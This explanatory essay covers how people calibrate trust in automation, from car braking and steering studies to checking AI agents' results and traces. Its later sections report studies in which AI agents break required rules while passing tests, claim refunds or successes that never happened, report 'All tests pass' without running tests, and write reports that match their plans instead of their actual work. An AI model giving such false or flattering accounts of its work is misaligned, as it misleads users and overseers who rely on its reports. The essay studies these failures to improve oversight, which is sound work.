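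The design of the controls can change how ready people are to step in. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey of 1,260 owners of cars that control both steering and speed but still need supervision. Some of these cars keep the automation on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch it off until the driver reactivates it. Owners of the first kind were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in situations that would make most drivers uneasy.

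Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, suggests that people are less inclined to intervene when they have to turn the system back on every time. If she is right, drivers may hold back more because intervening is a nuisance than because they trust the car. But the survey asked owners what they would do, and cautious people may have bought different cars from less cautious people.

### False alarms and missed hazards

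A warning system can miss a hazard or sound when there is none. A system that acts can make a false intervention, such as braking for a hazard that isn't there. Most experiments on trust and errors in driving have studied warnings, and they suggest that drivers respond differently to different kinds of error.

Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms from unnecessary ones. A false alarm seems random, and the driver can't tell what caused it. An unnecessary alarm responds to something real that she can identify but doesn't consider dangerous, such as a parked car that moves a little towards her lane.

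Sixty-four drivers took a simulated journey with 17 events, only five of which required action to avoid a crash. One group heard alarms only for those five. Two other groups each heard 17 alarms, 12 of them unneeded, so 29% of their alarms were correct. For one of these groups, the unneeded alarms accompanied harmless events, and for the other, they came at seemingly random moments. A fourth group had no warnings.

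On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.3 for the accurate system, 3.8 for the one with unnecessary alarms and 2.5 for the one with false alarms. Drivers trusted a system that was usually wrong at least as much as one that was always right, provided they could understand its mistakes. They braked after 82% of unnecessary alarms but only 35% of false ones. That difference overstates the alarms' effect on braking, because a car edging into the road is a reason to brake even without an alarm.

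The experience also affected how drivers handled real hazards later. Those who had heard unnecessary alarms braked more often, while those who had heard false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. But when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end, the type of system made no clear difference.

People may not forgive an unneeded action as easily as an unneeded alarm. If a booking agent cancels a trip because a storm is forecast and the storm never arrives, the traveller can see why the agent cancelled, but she has still lost her hotel room. The experiment suggests that she would be less forgiving if she could find no reason for the cancellation.

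Missed hazards may damage trust more than false alarms do. Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers’ Trust in Warning Systems*, had people drive behind a car that braked suddenly once in each of 15 trials. In trials 7 to 9, eight people experienced false alarms, and nine others got no warning when the car ahead braked. Trust fell in both groups, but further after the missed warnings. In the group with false alarms, trust and reaction times hadn't fully recovered after six more trials in which the system worked correctly.

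When the system gave no warning, drivers braked later than they did without a warning system. Those who had trusted it most tended to be slowest, though one of the nine didn't fit the pattern. With so few people, neither this nor the comparison between the two kinds of error is strong evidence. But the delay would make sense if drivers had begun to wait for the alarm, a form of the complacency people show with other automation.

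Two later simulator experiments extended the question to automatic emergency braking. In the first, from 2019, three groups of drivers each experienced nine events. The system missed harmless hazards for one group, braked falsely for another and worked perfectly for the third. It then failed to detect a pedestrian. Drivers who had learned to expect misses were better at avoiding the pedestrian than the other two groups.

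*Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) reports a similar pattern among 48 drivers who had to monitor a simulated autonomous car for failures. Those whose cars had less sensitive braking systems were more vigilant and did better in a potentially fatal failure. Drivers did worse when the car had more autonomy, whichever kind of error they had seen before.

The loss of trust after a miss may therefore be useful, because it keeps people ready for the next miss. False braking gives a driver reason to distrust the system, but it doesn't teach her to look for what the system overlooks. The same could be true of agents. A traveller whose agent once failed to notice an airline strike might start checking for strikes. If the agent instead kept cancelling trips needlessly, she might just stop using it.

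### When a car brakes for nothing

A designer has to decide how certain a car must be before it responds, and that should depend on the harm a mistaken response would do. Suppose that failing to respond to a real hazard costs 100 units of harm, a false beep costs 1 and false hard braking costs 25. Suppose also that responding to a real hazard always prevents the crash. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, the car should respond when

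100 × p > (1 − p) × cost of a false response

The probability p has to exceed 1/101, or about 1%, for a beep and 25/125, or 20%, for braking. So a well-designed car should warn about many things it doesn't brake for. Its driver will experience more false alarms and fewer false interventions, but also more cases in which the car warned her and left the braking to her. These different mixtures of errors may partly explain differences in trust between the two systems.

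False braking also endangers other people. A false alarm mostly bothers the driver who hears it, but if her car stops suddenly, the car behind may hit it. Claims Journal's *U.S. Probes Nissan's Top Model Over Sudden Unintended Braking* (2019) reported more than 840 complaints about emergency braking in Nissan's Rogue, with 14 crashes and five injuries. According to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, later stepped up a similar inquiry into two Honda models.

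Automatic emergency brakes have also activated falsely in lorries. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) extends an investigation of about 250,000 Daimler lorries. The agency had reviewed 347 reports that might involve the fault, of which 24 mentioned a crash, 13 an injury and one a death. Daimler said that the vast majority of false activations were very brief and slowed the lorry by five miles an hour.

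An investigation of Tesla's cruise control and Autopilot ended differently. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) identifies 25,900 cars with reports of unexpected braking, about 3.7% of the 695,000 under investigation, but no crashes. Drivers typically described a sudden drop of 10 to 20 miles an hour with nothing ahead, often on sunny roads with shadows, and overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. Tesla updated its software in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. NHTSA closed the case in June 2026 but noted that closing it was not a finding that no defect existed.

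The Tesla inquiry excluded emergency braking, so it provides little evidence about the Nissan and Daimler systems. Complaints are also a poor measure of how often cars brake falsely, because drivers are more likely to report an event if it ends in a crash or if they have just read about similar events in the news. But the Tesla reports show drivers recognising an unneeded action and correcting it within seconds.

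A system that makes such mistakes can still be worth having. Cox and colleagues cite studies in which collision warning with automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by up to half. IIHS describes an analysis in which 2017–19 Nissan Rogues with these features had 8% fewer insurance claims for damage to other vehicles. Adaptive cruise control and Nissan's partial automation brought no additional benefit.

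Cox and colleagues cite estimates of 3% to 11% fewer lane-departure crashes with a lane warning, and slightly larger reductions with steering. Yet the IIHS employees trusted the steering less. Their trust may still have matched their experience, because many complained that the system recognised lane markings inconsistently. Steering assistance that often fails can still prevent more crashes than a reliable warning that drivers ignore or turn off.

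### A month with a system that takes the wheel

First impressions of an acting system may be a poor guide to how people feel once they understand it. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Drivers' Behavioral Adaptation to an Adaptive Collision Avoidance System*, Muslim and Itoh (2020) had 42 people at the University of Tsukuba in Japan drive a simulator once a week for four weeks. The drivers had to overtake slow vehicles, sometimes while another car was dangerously close in the next lane.

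For most hazards, the system sounded an alarm and made the steering wheel harder to turn, but a determined driver could overcome the resistance. If the other car was completely hidden in the blind spot, the system disconnected the steering wheel and steered by itself, so the driver controlled only the pedals.

In the first week, drivers had no help and crashed in 77 of 168 dangerous manoeuvres. With the system and a short manual, they crashed in 26. The number fell to 8 after half an hour of training with an illustrated guide in the third week, and to zero after half an hour of practical training in the fourth. Muslim and Itoh counted a crash whenever the cars came within one second of colliding, and the drivers couldn't see or feel these crashes.

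People had little trust in the system when they first used it, although it had already prevented many crashes. They also turned the wheel further than they had without it (an average of up to about 10 degrees, compared with 6), which suggests that they were resisting its steering or didn't know how to respond to it. By the last week, the average had fallen to about 2 degrees.

Drivers felt they understood the system better each week. Their trust rose in the third week and dipped slightly in the fourth, though the dip could be due to chance (p = 0.0501). Muslim and Itoh argue that better understanding made drivers' trust more appropriate, though not necessarily higher. That is plausible in general, and the drivers' ratings did become more alike. But the simulated system was completely reliable, so it isn't clear why well-calibrated trust would have fallen.

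Everybody went through the four stages in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effects of training and practice. It also can't show whether people trusted steering they could resist more than automatic steering, because they rated the system as a whole and the two types of steering dealt with different hazards. In the blind-spot scenario, where the system took over completely, crashes fell from 35 to 9 out of 42 when drivers first had its help. When a fast car approached from behind and the wheel only stiffened, crashes fell from 21 to 16. Crashes nearly disappeared in the other two scenarios with a stiffened wheel.

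The first week with the system may be the most relevant to agents, because few people train for half an hour before letting software book a flight. Someone who dislikes an agent after one try may be reacting to their own confusion as well as to the agent's performance.

### How driving differs from using an agent

A driver can usually override her car within seconds. If it brakes for a shadow, she can press the accelerator before it has slowed by 20 miles an hour. An AI agent may work for many minutes while its user does something else, so she may have several finished actions to undo by the time she looks. But she also has time to think, unlike a driver whose car suddenly turns the wheel. Some of the distrust of automatic steering may come from being startled, which is less likely with an agent that edits a spreadsheet.

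Driver assistance also has a narrow job, and people largely agree on what it is. If there was nothing on the road, the car shouldn't have braked. But whether an agent's action was a false intervention can depend on what its user wanted. An agent that moves a meeting to avoid a clash would help one user but annoy another who had planned to skip one of the two.

A driver feels the brakes and sees the car move, so she can hardly miss a false intervention, and she can check it against the road in front of her. A traveller whose agent mistakenly buys a ticket for August gets no such physical signal, and the wrong ticket looks much like the right one. Findings about how trust falls after false braking therefore apply mainly to agent errors that users notice.

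Finally, a driver has a licence, a seat at the controls and usually years of practice. She can tell that a car steers badly because she knows how to steer. But people may use an AI agent because they don't know how to do the task themselves, as when someone who has never filed a tax return asks an agent to prepare one. That person can't judge from experience which of the agent's actions were unnecessary.

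## What can users learn about an agent from its results alone?

Users can learn little about an agent from a few good results, because careful and careless agents both produce them most of the time. They can learn more when they are able to check results properly, soon afterwards, and over many similar tasks.

A traveller whose agent plans a trip to Lisbon may see only the itinerary and how the journey went. An adviser would propose an airline, a connection and a type of fare, and she could judge each proposal separately. If the connection was bad and the fare was good, she would learn to check connections. An agent makes all these choices itself, and she judges them together by whether she reached Lisbon. If she didn't, she may not know which choice was to blame, and even a successful trip may have included a bad choice.

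### Four ways a booking can turn out

Suppose the trip involves changing planes in Madrid, and the traveller has asked for a refundable ticket.

| Case | What the agent did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Good process, good result | Allowed two hours to change planes | She arrived on time |
| Good process, bad luck | Allowed two hours to change planes | Her first flight was three hours late and she missed her meeting |
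| Bad process, good luck | Allowed 35 minutes without checking how long the change takes | Her first flight landed early and she arrived on time |
| Silent error | Allowed two hours, but bought a non-refundable ticket | She arrived on time and didn't notice |

She arrives on time in three of the four cases and misses her meeting in the fourth, even though the agent did its job. If she judges by arrival alone, she will drop an agent that plans sensibly and keep one that will eventually leave her stranded in Madrid.

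A silent error is a mistake that leaves the result looking correct. In the table, the traveller has lost the right to a refund, and she will find out only if she needs to cancel. The lucky booking is different because nothing was wrong with it by the time she landed. Even a careful agent can make a silent error, for example by misreading the fare conditions.

In tests, language-model agents have reached many good results through a flawed process. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score on a customer-service test. The test checks the final state of a database and what the agent finally tells the customer. In 48 of the runs (83%), the agent had broken at least one rule about how to do the work.

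Not all of these violations would worry a customer. One common violation was doing a sum without the required calculator, as when the agent correctly stated that $248 + $259 = $507. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for tasks that an agent completes by breaking rules. These violations can be more serious, such as skipping a required policy check or making up a communication. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), *Beyond Task Completion* found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on a similar test.

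### What ten good results prove

Suppose the traveller's agent is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful agent produces an acceptable-looking result 95% of the time and a careless one 90% of the time. She uses hers for ten bookings, and all ten look fine. Under Bayes' rule, each good result multiplies the odds that the agent is careful by 0.95/0.90. The odds started at 1 to 1, so after ten good results they are

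(0.95 / 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 1.72 to 1

The probability that the agent is careful has risen from 50% to 1.72/2.72, or about 63%.

Now suppose that she sees one step of the work instead of the result, such as whether the agent read the fare conditions before paying. A careful agent does this 95% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. After ten passes, the odds are

(0.95 / 0.50)¹⁰ ≈ 613 to 1

The probability that the agent is careful is now over 99%.

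The step is more informative because the two agents differ more on it. If both read the fare conditions 95% of the time, ten passes would leave her estimate at 50%, so watching an agent work is useful only if she watches a step on which good and bad agents differ. The calculation assumes she knows these rates, which real users rarely do.

She learns more from a bad result than from a good one. The careless agent fails twice as often, so one failure halves the odds that hers is careful, and it takes about 13 good results to restore them. Even a long record can be ambiguous. A careful agent averages five failures in 100 bookings, but if she saw exactly that record, the probability that her agent was careful would be only about 84%.

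She might also want to know how often the agent fails, whatever its type. Suppose it completes 30 independent tasks without a failure. An agent that fails 10% of the time would do this about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). At 95% confidence, she can rule out failure rates above about 9.5%, but not lower rates. To rule out rates above 1%, she would need about 300 tasks without a failure. Someone who flies once a month would take 25 years to book that many flights.

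The tasks also have to resemble the ones she will give it next. If all 30 trips were after the 12th of the month, an agent that puts the month first in dates would not have confused any of them, but it could mistake 8 June for 6 August on a later trip.

### Mistakes that good results hide

Silent errors help to explain how a careless agent can look almost as good as a careful one. Suppose that 15 of every 90 acceptable-looking results from the careless agent contain a hidden mistake, compared with one of every 95 from the careful agent. Someone who could spot these mistakes would see success rates of 75% for the careless agent and 94% for the careful one. Ten correct results would then raise the probability that the agent is careful to just over 90%, compared with 63% after ten results that only look acceptable.

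Programmers often judge code by whether it passes a set of tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) analysed 1,030 runs by coding agents and confirmed 170 silent failures, about one run in six, in which code could pass its tests and still be insecure. The researchers chose tasks that involved security, so the rate for ordinary programming may be quite different.

An agent's own report is weaker evidence than the result itself. Advani studied "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database has no record of one. Among 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, false success made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks. Because most tasks succeeded, false success occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail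 conversations.

In telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of things independently, only 3% of failures were false successes. This suggests that independent checks help, but telecom was the only area that had them, and Advani notes that more such areas are needed to establish the cause. Newer agents might also do better or worse, since false successes ranged from 13% to 79% of failures across the eight model families he tested, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

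Advani also asked other language models to read the conversations and judge whether the agent had succeeded. They scored at most 0.65 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, largely because confident closing messages misled them. He didn't test human readers, but a traveller who relies on her agent's cheerful summary is using the same kind of evidence. She would do better to look up the booking on the airline's website.

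### Why people judge decisions by their results

Results influence how people judge a decision, even when they have better information about it. The classic evidence is five experiments in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988). To separate bias from sensible inference, Baron and Hershey told participants the odds that the decision-maker had faced. The result then gave participants no further information about the quality of the decision, so it shouldn't have changed their ratings.

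In the first experiment, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

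The fifth experiment is closer to the choice an agent's user faces. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that another student was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mix. The other student chose each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. The participants then said whether they would let that student choose for them again.

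After two wins, 18 of 56 participants became more willing to let the other student decide, and one became less willing. After two losses, five of 55 became more willing and 20 became less willing. In some versions the loser had chosen better, leaving the unknown deck after it produced a black card, whereas the winner left it after a red one. Luck swayed a large minority of the participants, but 67 of the 111 didn't change their answers at all.

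A much larger replication supports the main finding. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the bypass case to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. When the patient made the decision himself, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90.

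*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, included a similar question about a decision to operate. The decision's average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, even though the failed operation apparently had the lower death rate (2% instead of 8%), which should have made the decision look better. Related findings may be less robust, since *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* failed to reproduce an effect of chance outcomes on how ethical people considered a decision to be.

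It is less clear how much of the effect is a bias. Most people in the replication thought they should take the outcome into account. If they suspected the physician knew something about the patient that they didn't, the patient's death would be some evidence of bad judgement. Baron and Hershey were aware of this problem. Lipshitz (1995) recounts in *Judgment by Outcomes* that they later criticised research in this area for failing to establish that judging by outcomes is a bias.

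Their fourth experiment comes closest to settling the matter. They told 29 students that the physician knew no more than the students did and didn't perform the operation, and they excluded the ratings of students who thought that outcomes should count. Good outcomes still raised ratings of the decisions, but only by about 3 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In the replication, the 44 people who said that outcomes shouldn't count showed a larger gap in their ratings (1.71 and 0.96 on the shorter scale), perhaps because nobody had told them that the physician had no extra information. The pure bias therefore seems real but may be modest when people know all the facts. An agent's user usually doesn't know them all, so she has more reason to consider the result but can also more easily give it too much weight.

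*Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025) tested for outcome bias when an algorithm is involved. In the experiment, one participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could make the decision personally or use an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalised the second. The investment's result influenced the reward or penalty whether or not the second participant had used the algorithm. However, a human always received the reward or penalty, so the experiment can't show how people judge an AI agent. A direct test would give people agents that follow the same process but have different luck, and record which ones they keep using.

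### When watching the work adds something

Economists study a similar problem with employees. In principal-agent theory, a "principal" hires an "agent", usually a person, whose effort she can't observe. The result depends on both effort and chance. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when the principal gains from information beyond the result.

One of his examples is a repairman whose effort affects how long a machine keeps running. Suppose that breakdowns happen at random, that the parts he works on last an average of 12 months after a careful repair and six after a careless one, and that he is equally likely to have been careful or careless. If one of those parts fails after three months, the probability that he was careful falls from 50% to about 39%. But if a part he had no control over fails then, his own work has lasted three months, and the probability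 rises to about 56%. An owner who knows only that the machine stopped can't tell whether the breakdown is evidence of careful or careless work.

Holmstrom gives a general condition for when the extra information is useless. Let x be the result, y the extra observation and a the agent's conduct. Then y adds nothing if the probability of seeing x and y together can be written as

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

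Conduct appears only in h, which doesn't contain y. So once the principal knows the result, she can't learn anything more about conduct from the extra observation. Holmstrom shows that in all other cases, both sides can benefit from using the observation in their contract, however noisy it is, if it costs nothing. Economists call this the informativeness principle, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* describes it as widely believed to be the most robust result in its field.

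If the traveller asks for a particular flight at a particular price and her ticket matches, a record of the agent's clicks will add little about how well it did what she asked. Harris and Raviv (1979) similarly found no benefit from monitoring when the principal can tell afterwards exactly how conduct led to the result. But if she asks for a sensible connection, whether she arrives on time depends on luck as well as the agent's care. She would learn something new from a record showing that the agent checked the transfer time, provided she can make sense of it.

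Some of this theory doesn't apply to software. Holmstrom's worker dislikes effort and responds to pay, so observing him can also make him work harder. The traveller doesn't pay her agent a wage, and watching it may not make it behave any better. But the reasoning about evidence still holds, because it requires only that conduct and chance both affect the result.

Results may also cover only part of the job. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmström describes moving from models narrowly focused on pay for performance to models of employees with several tasks. A booking agent also has several tasks, such as finding a low fare and keeping card details safe, and the ticket price is evidence about only the first.

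Holmstrom discusses two ways to spend less time watching an agent: investigating only after bad results, and investigating at random. The first won't uncover lucky bookings or silent errors, because neither prompts an investigation. Random checks can find both. For example, the traveller could check one booking in five, chosen at random, to see whether the agent had read the fare conditions. With the rates from the earlier example, if the agent passed all eight checks over 40 bookings, she could be more than 99% sure that it was careful.

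### When results are enough

There is a good case for judging agents by results. A traveller whose agent books her trip to Lisbon wants to arrive on time, and once she is there, it hardly matters whether the agent was careful or lucky. The difference matters when she decides whether to let the agent book her next trip.

How careful an agent's process looks can also be a poor guide to its results. An agent might read every fare condition and still choose badly, while the agent that did its sums without a calculator got the right answer. Baron and Hershey accept that people sometimes have to judge decisions by their outcomes because they have little other information. A user who knows nothing about how an agent works can reasonably suspect after a bad result that it made a bad decision.

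Some results are easy to check, such as the date on a ticket the agent booked. If only the date could be wrong, a user wouldn't need to know how the agent chose it. But she might not discover a problem with the refund conditions until months later.

Results are more useful to someone with many tasks. A company that books 300 flights a month could learn as much in a month as the traveller would in 25 years. But the company also needs prompt feedback. If the agent keeps buying non-refundable tickets and nobody notices for six months, it will have bought 1,800 of them.

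Judging an agent by its results is sound when users can distinguish a correct result from one that only looks correct, and when they learn of failures soon enough to change what they delegate. They also need enough similar tasks to tell whether the agent fails more often than they would accept, which depends on the harm a failure would do. A traveller might accept a 5% chance of losing €94 on a wrong ticket, and a few dozen bookings could give her a rough idea of whether her agent is much worse than that. She might not accept even a 0.1% chance that it will send a confidential file to the wrong person. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, she would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure.

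The agent also has to stay the same while she collects this evidence. If its maker replaces the underlying language model after her thirtieth booking, she can infer less about the next booking from the first 30 results.

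## Do people find an agent's errors when they can inspect its work?

In recent experiments, people who inspected an agent's work missed between about a third and three fifths of its errors, often while feeling confident. Better-organised records made people faster and more confident, but there is little evidence that they helped people find more errors.

A traveller who can't learn much from a good itinerary might open the agent's record of how it booked the trip. This record, often called a trace, can include screenshots and list every page the agent visited, every click it made and the reasons it gave.

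### Pizza, tuna and an aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a computer-use agent that operates a web browser by clicking, typing and reading the screen. Its record contains a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and a final answer.

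In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time. They could correct the agent as it worked, but many finished tasks were still wrong: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten lists of tuna recipes, and ten of twelve calculations of what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the record listed three items added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.

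Participants found the record long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three shorter displays for the second study. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with underlined phrases that opened screenshots. A checklist, also linked to screenshots, showed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants came back to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct. They could still open the full record.

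| Display | Accuracy when the answer was wrong | Accuracy when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The checklist looks best, but each display had its own three tasks, so the checklist's may have been easier. People also spent over two minutes longer with the checklist.

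Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right website, searched and compared prices without showing that it ticked the wrong box.

### Faster and surer, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist. Clicking on a requirement took people to the relevant line of the record and highlighted the evidence in a screenshot. A symbol showed whether the agent had met the requirement, contradicted it or left it unresolved. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, four with the ordinary record and four with the new interface.

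Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary record and 77% with the new interface. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each. The entire difference came from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary record.

Confidence did change. These are the averages on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What the participant did | Ordinary record | New interface |
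|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Caught a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

With the ordinary record, people who accepted an answer were 1.41 points more confident when it was correct, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have caught some of the errors. With the new interface, people were about equally confident in the right and wrong answers they accepted, so rechecking the doubtful ones would have helped much less.

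These figures come from only 11 missed errors per interface, and the rise in confidence could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. The gain in speed is even less certain. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary record, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

The symbols may have been part of the problem. The researchers made them by hand and deliberately based them on the agent's account. If the agent had wrongly recorded that it met a requirement, participants saw a green tick, which repeated the mistake in a more convincing form.

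Participants could also browse the web freely, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces. They caught 13 of 24 errors, but several said they would make less effort in everyday life.

### Code that passes its checks

Errors in code allow a cleaner test, because researchers can plant them and see who fixes them. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Interviewees said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this on purpose, while others realized it only afterwards. One of the latter started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Interviews can't show how often people fail to notice, so the researchers followed up with an experiment.

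In the study, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code for two tasks, code with a silent error for two, and code that visibly failed for two. Automatic checks ran before each submission. Code with a silent error passed these checks, while code that visibly failed produced a message explaining the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

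Participants readily noticed the visible failures, unsurprisingly, because they had to pass the checks before moving on. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent errors (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers traced how far people got with each silent error:

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
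| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Recognised the error | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more errors by other routes. The number of cases fell most between those where people checked the work at all and those where they checked something relevant to the error. In one task, the agent had to total customers' charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to "check" its code, wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should have been zero and wasn't. In five cases, people produced evidence like this and still didn't see what it meant, like the students in the space-capsule experiment who opened the right readings but accepted the wrong diagnosis.

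More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent errors. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegate work to AI agents were not clearly better at checking it.

The detection rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after participants had seen how well their earlier solutions had worked. More of them recognised the errors, though they didn't check more often and their confidence hardly changed. An obvious failure may also have made people more alert for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people faced those 11 errors, so the effect may not be real.

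### What eyes and heartbeats revealed

Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether poor checking could be detected from eye movements, recorded with smart glasses, or from heart and breathing measures, recorded with a watch. The results were mostly negative. Across all silent-error tasks, people who fixed the error moved their eyes less often than those who missed it. But among the 16 participants who fixed one silent error and missed the other, this difference disappeared on one measure and reversed on another. The heart and breathing measures didn't differ between fixed and missed errors.

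The share of time participants spent without typing was a better sign of whether they fixed the error. It was about 62% on tasks where they fixed the error and 43% where they missed it, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error, so this doesn't show that slower checking finds more errors.

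People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of success than their confidence. The 16 participants who found the bug in one task and missed it in the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, on the task where they succeeded. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the bug may have made them feel more thorough.

### Why a full record may not help

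Suppose the traveller's agent reads 8/6 as 6 August instead of 8 June, and the error is somewhere in a record of 60 actions. To catch the mistake, she has to find the relevant entry, understand it, doubt the agent's account of it and know what the agent should have done.

Checking an agent's log is tedious because most entries don't matter. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average run were needed to check the answer. The rest included loading pages, scrolling and abandoned searches.

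An entry can also be hard to interpret without its context. "Clicked Confirm" doesn't help the user check a booking unless she can see which date was on the page. A link to the page may not help either, because it can open without the filters and search terms that the agent used. A record of actions also doesn't list what the agent never considered, such as another airline. In the aquarium task, only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, although there are separate prices for residents.

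The agent also writes its own account of the work, and that account usually sounds plausible. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' final reports with automatic logs, using a collection of 5,851 real sessions. The average report mentioned about one in 11 actions. A typical session had 59 actions, so reports inevitably leave some out. Unsupported claims are a more serious problem. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had run no tests, and another reported creating a request to merge code when it had only looked at existing work.

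Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked by hand 99 claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, and found support in the logs for 36. The sample left out claims that the rules could match, so this isn't an overall accuracy rate. They also found that when agents departed from their plans, their reports tended to resemble the plan more than the work. A traveller who approves a sensible booking plan and then reads a report that matches it may therefore be reading about steps the agent didn't take.

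Even when an agent's record is complete and accurate, a user can find an error in it only if she knows what the right action was. If the agent booked her flight for the wrong date, she can spot the mistake when she reads "6 August" because she knows which date she meant. But she may not realize that a 35-minute connection in Madrid is too short if she doesn't know how long it takes to change planes there.

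Programmers have the same difficulty. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers judged whether AI-written assertions about short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result. Participants recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. Their confidence was around 4 out of 5 either way. In one case, 92% recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% noticed that the incorrect one mishandled duplicate values.

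Unlike Dissanayake and colleagues, Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better. Kaufman's participants answered a survey, whereas participants in the coding experiment could run their own tests. Skill may matter more when people can use it to produce new evidence.

### Logs, summaries, screenshots and evidence

If length and missing context are the main obstacles, a record that shows only the relevant evidence should help. Zhang and colleagues built a tool for this, which uses a language model to pick out the pages behind an agent's answer, reopens them with the agent's filters applied and highlights the important parts. If the agent searched for flats in the wrong town, the user can see the town's name and change it on the page.

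Fourteen people each did four tasks with the tool and four with an ordinary display, which showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step log. On tasks they got right, participants averaged 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. When the agent's answer was wrong, they submitted the right one 68% of the time with the tool and 61% without it, a difference of two answers out of 28. Average confidence rose much more, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but some participants checked only whether the agent had taken the expected steps, not whether those steps were correct.

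In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, written comments explaining what an assertion did gave no overall improvement, even when they were accurate. Comments that left out part of the assertion raised confidence from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5 compared with no comment, while accuracy was, if anything, lower (54% with these comments and 63% without).

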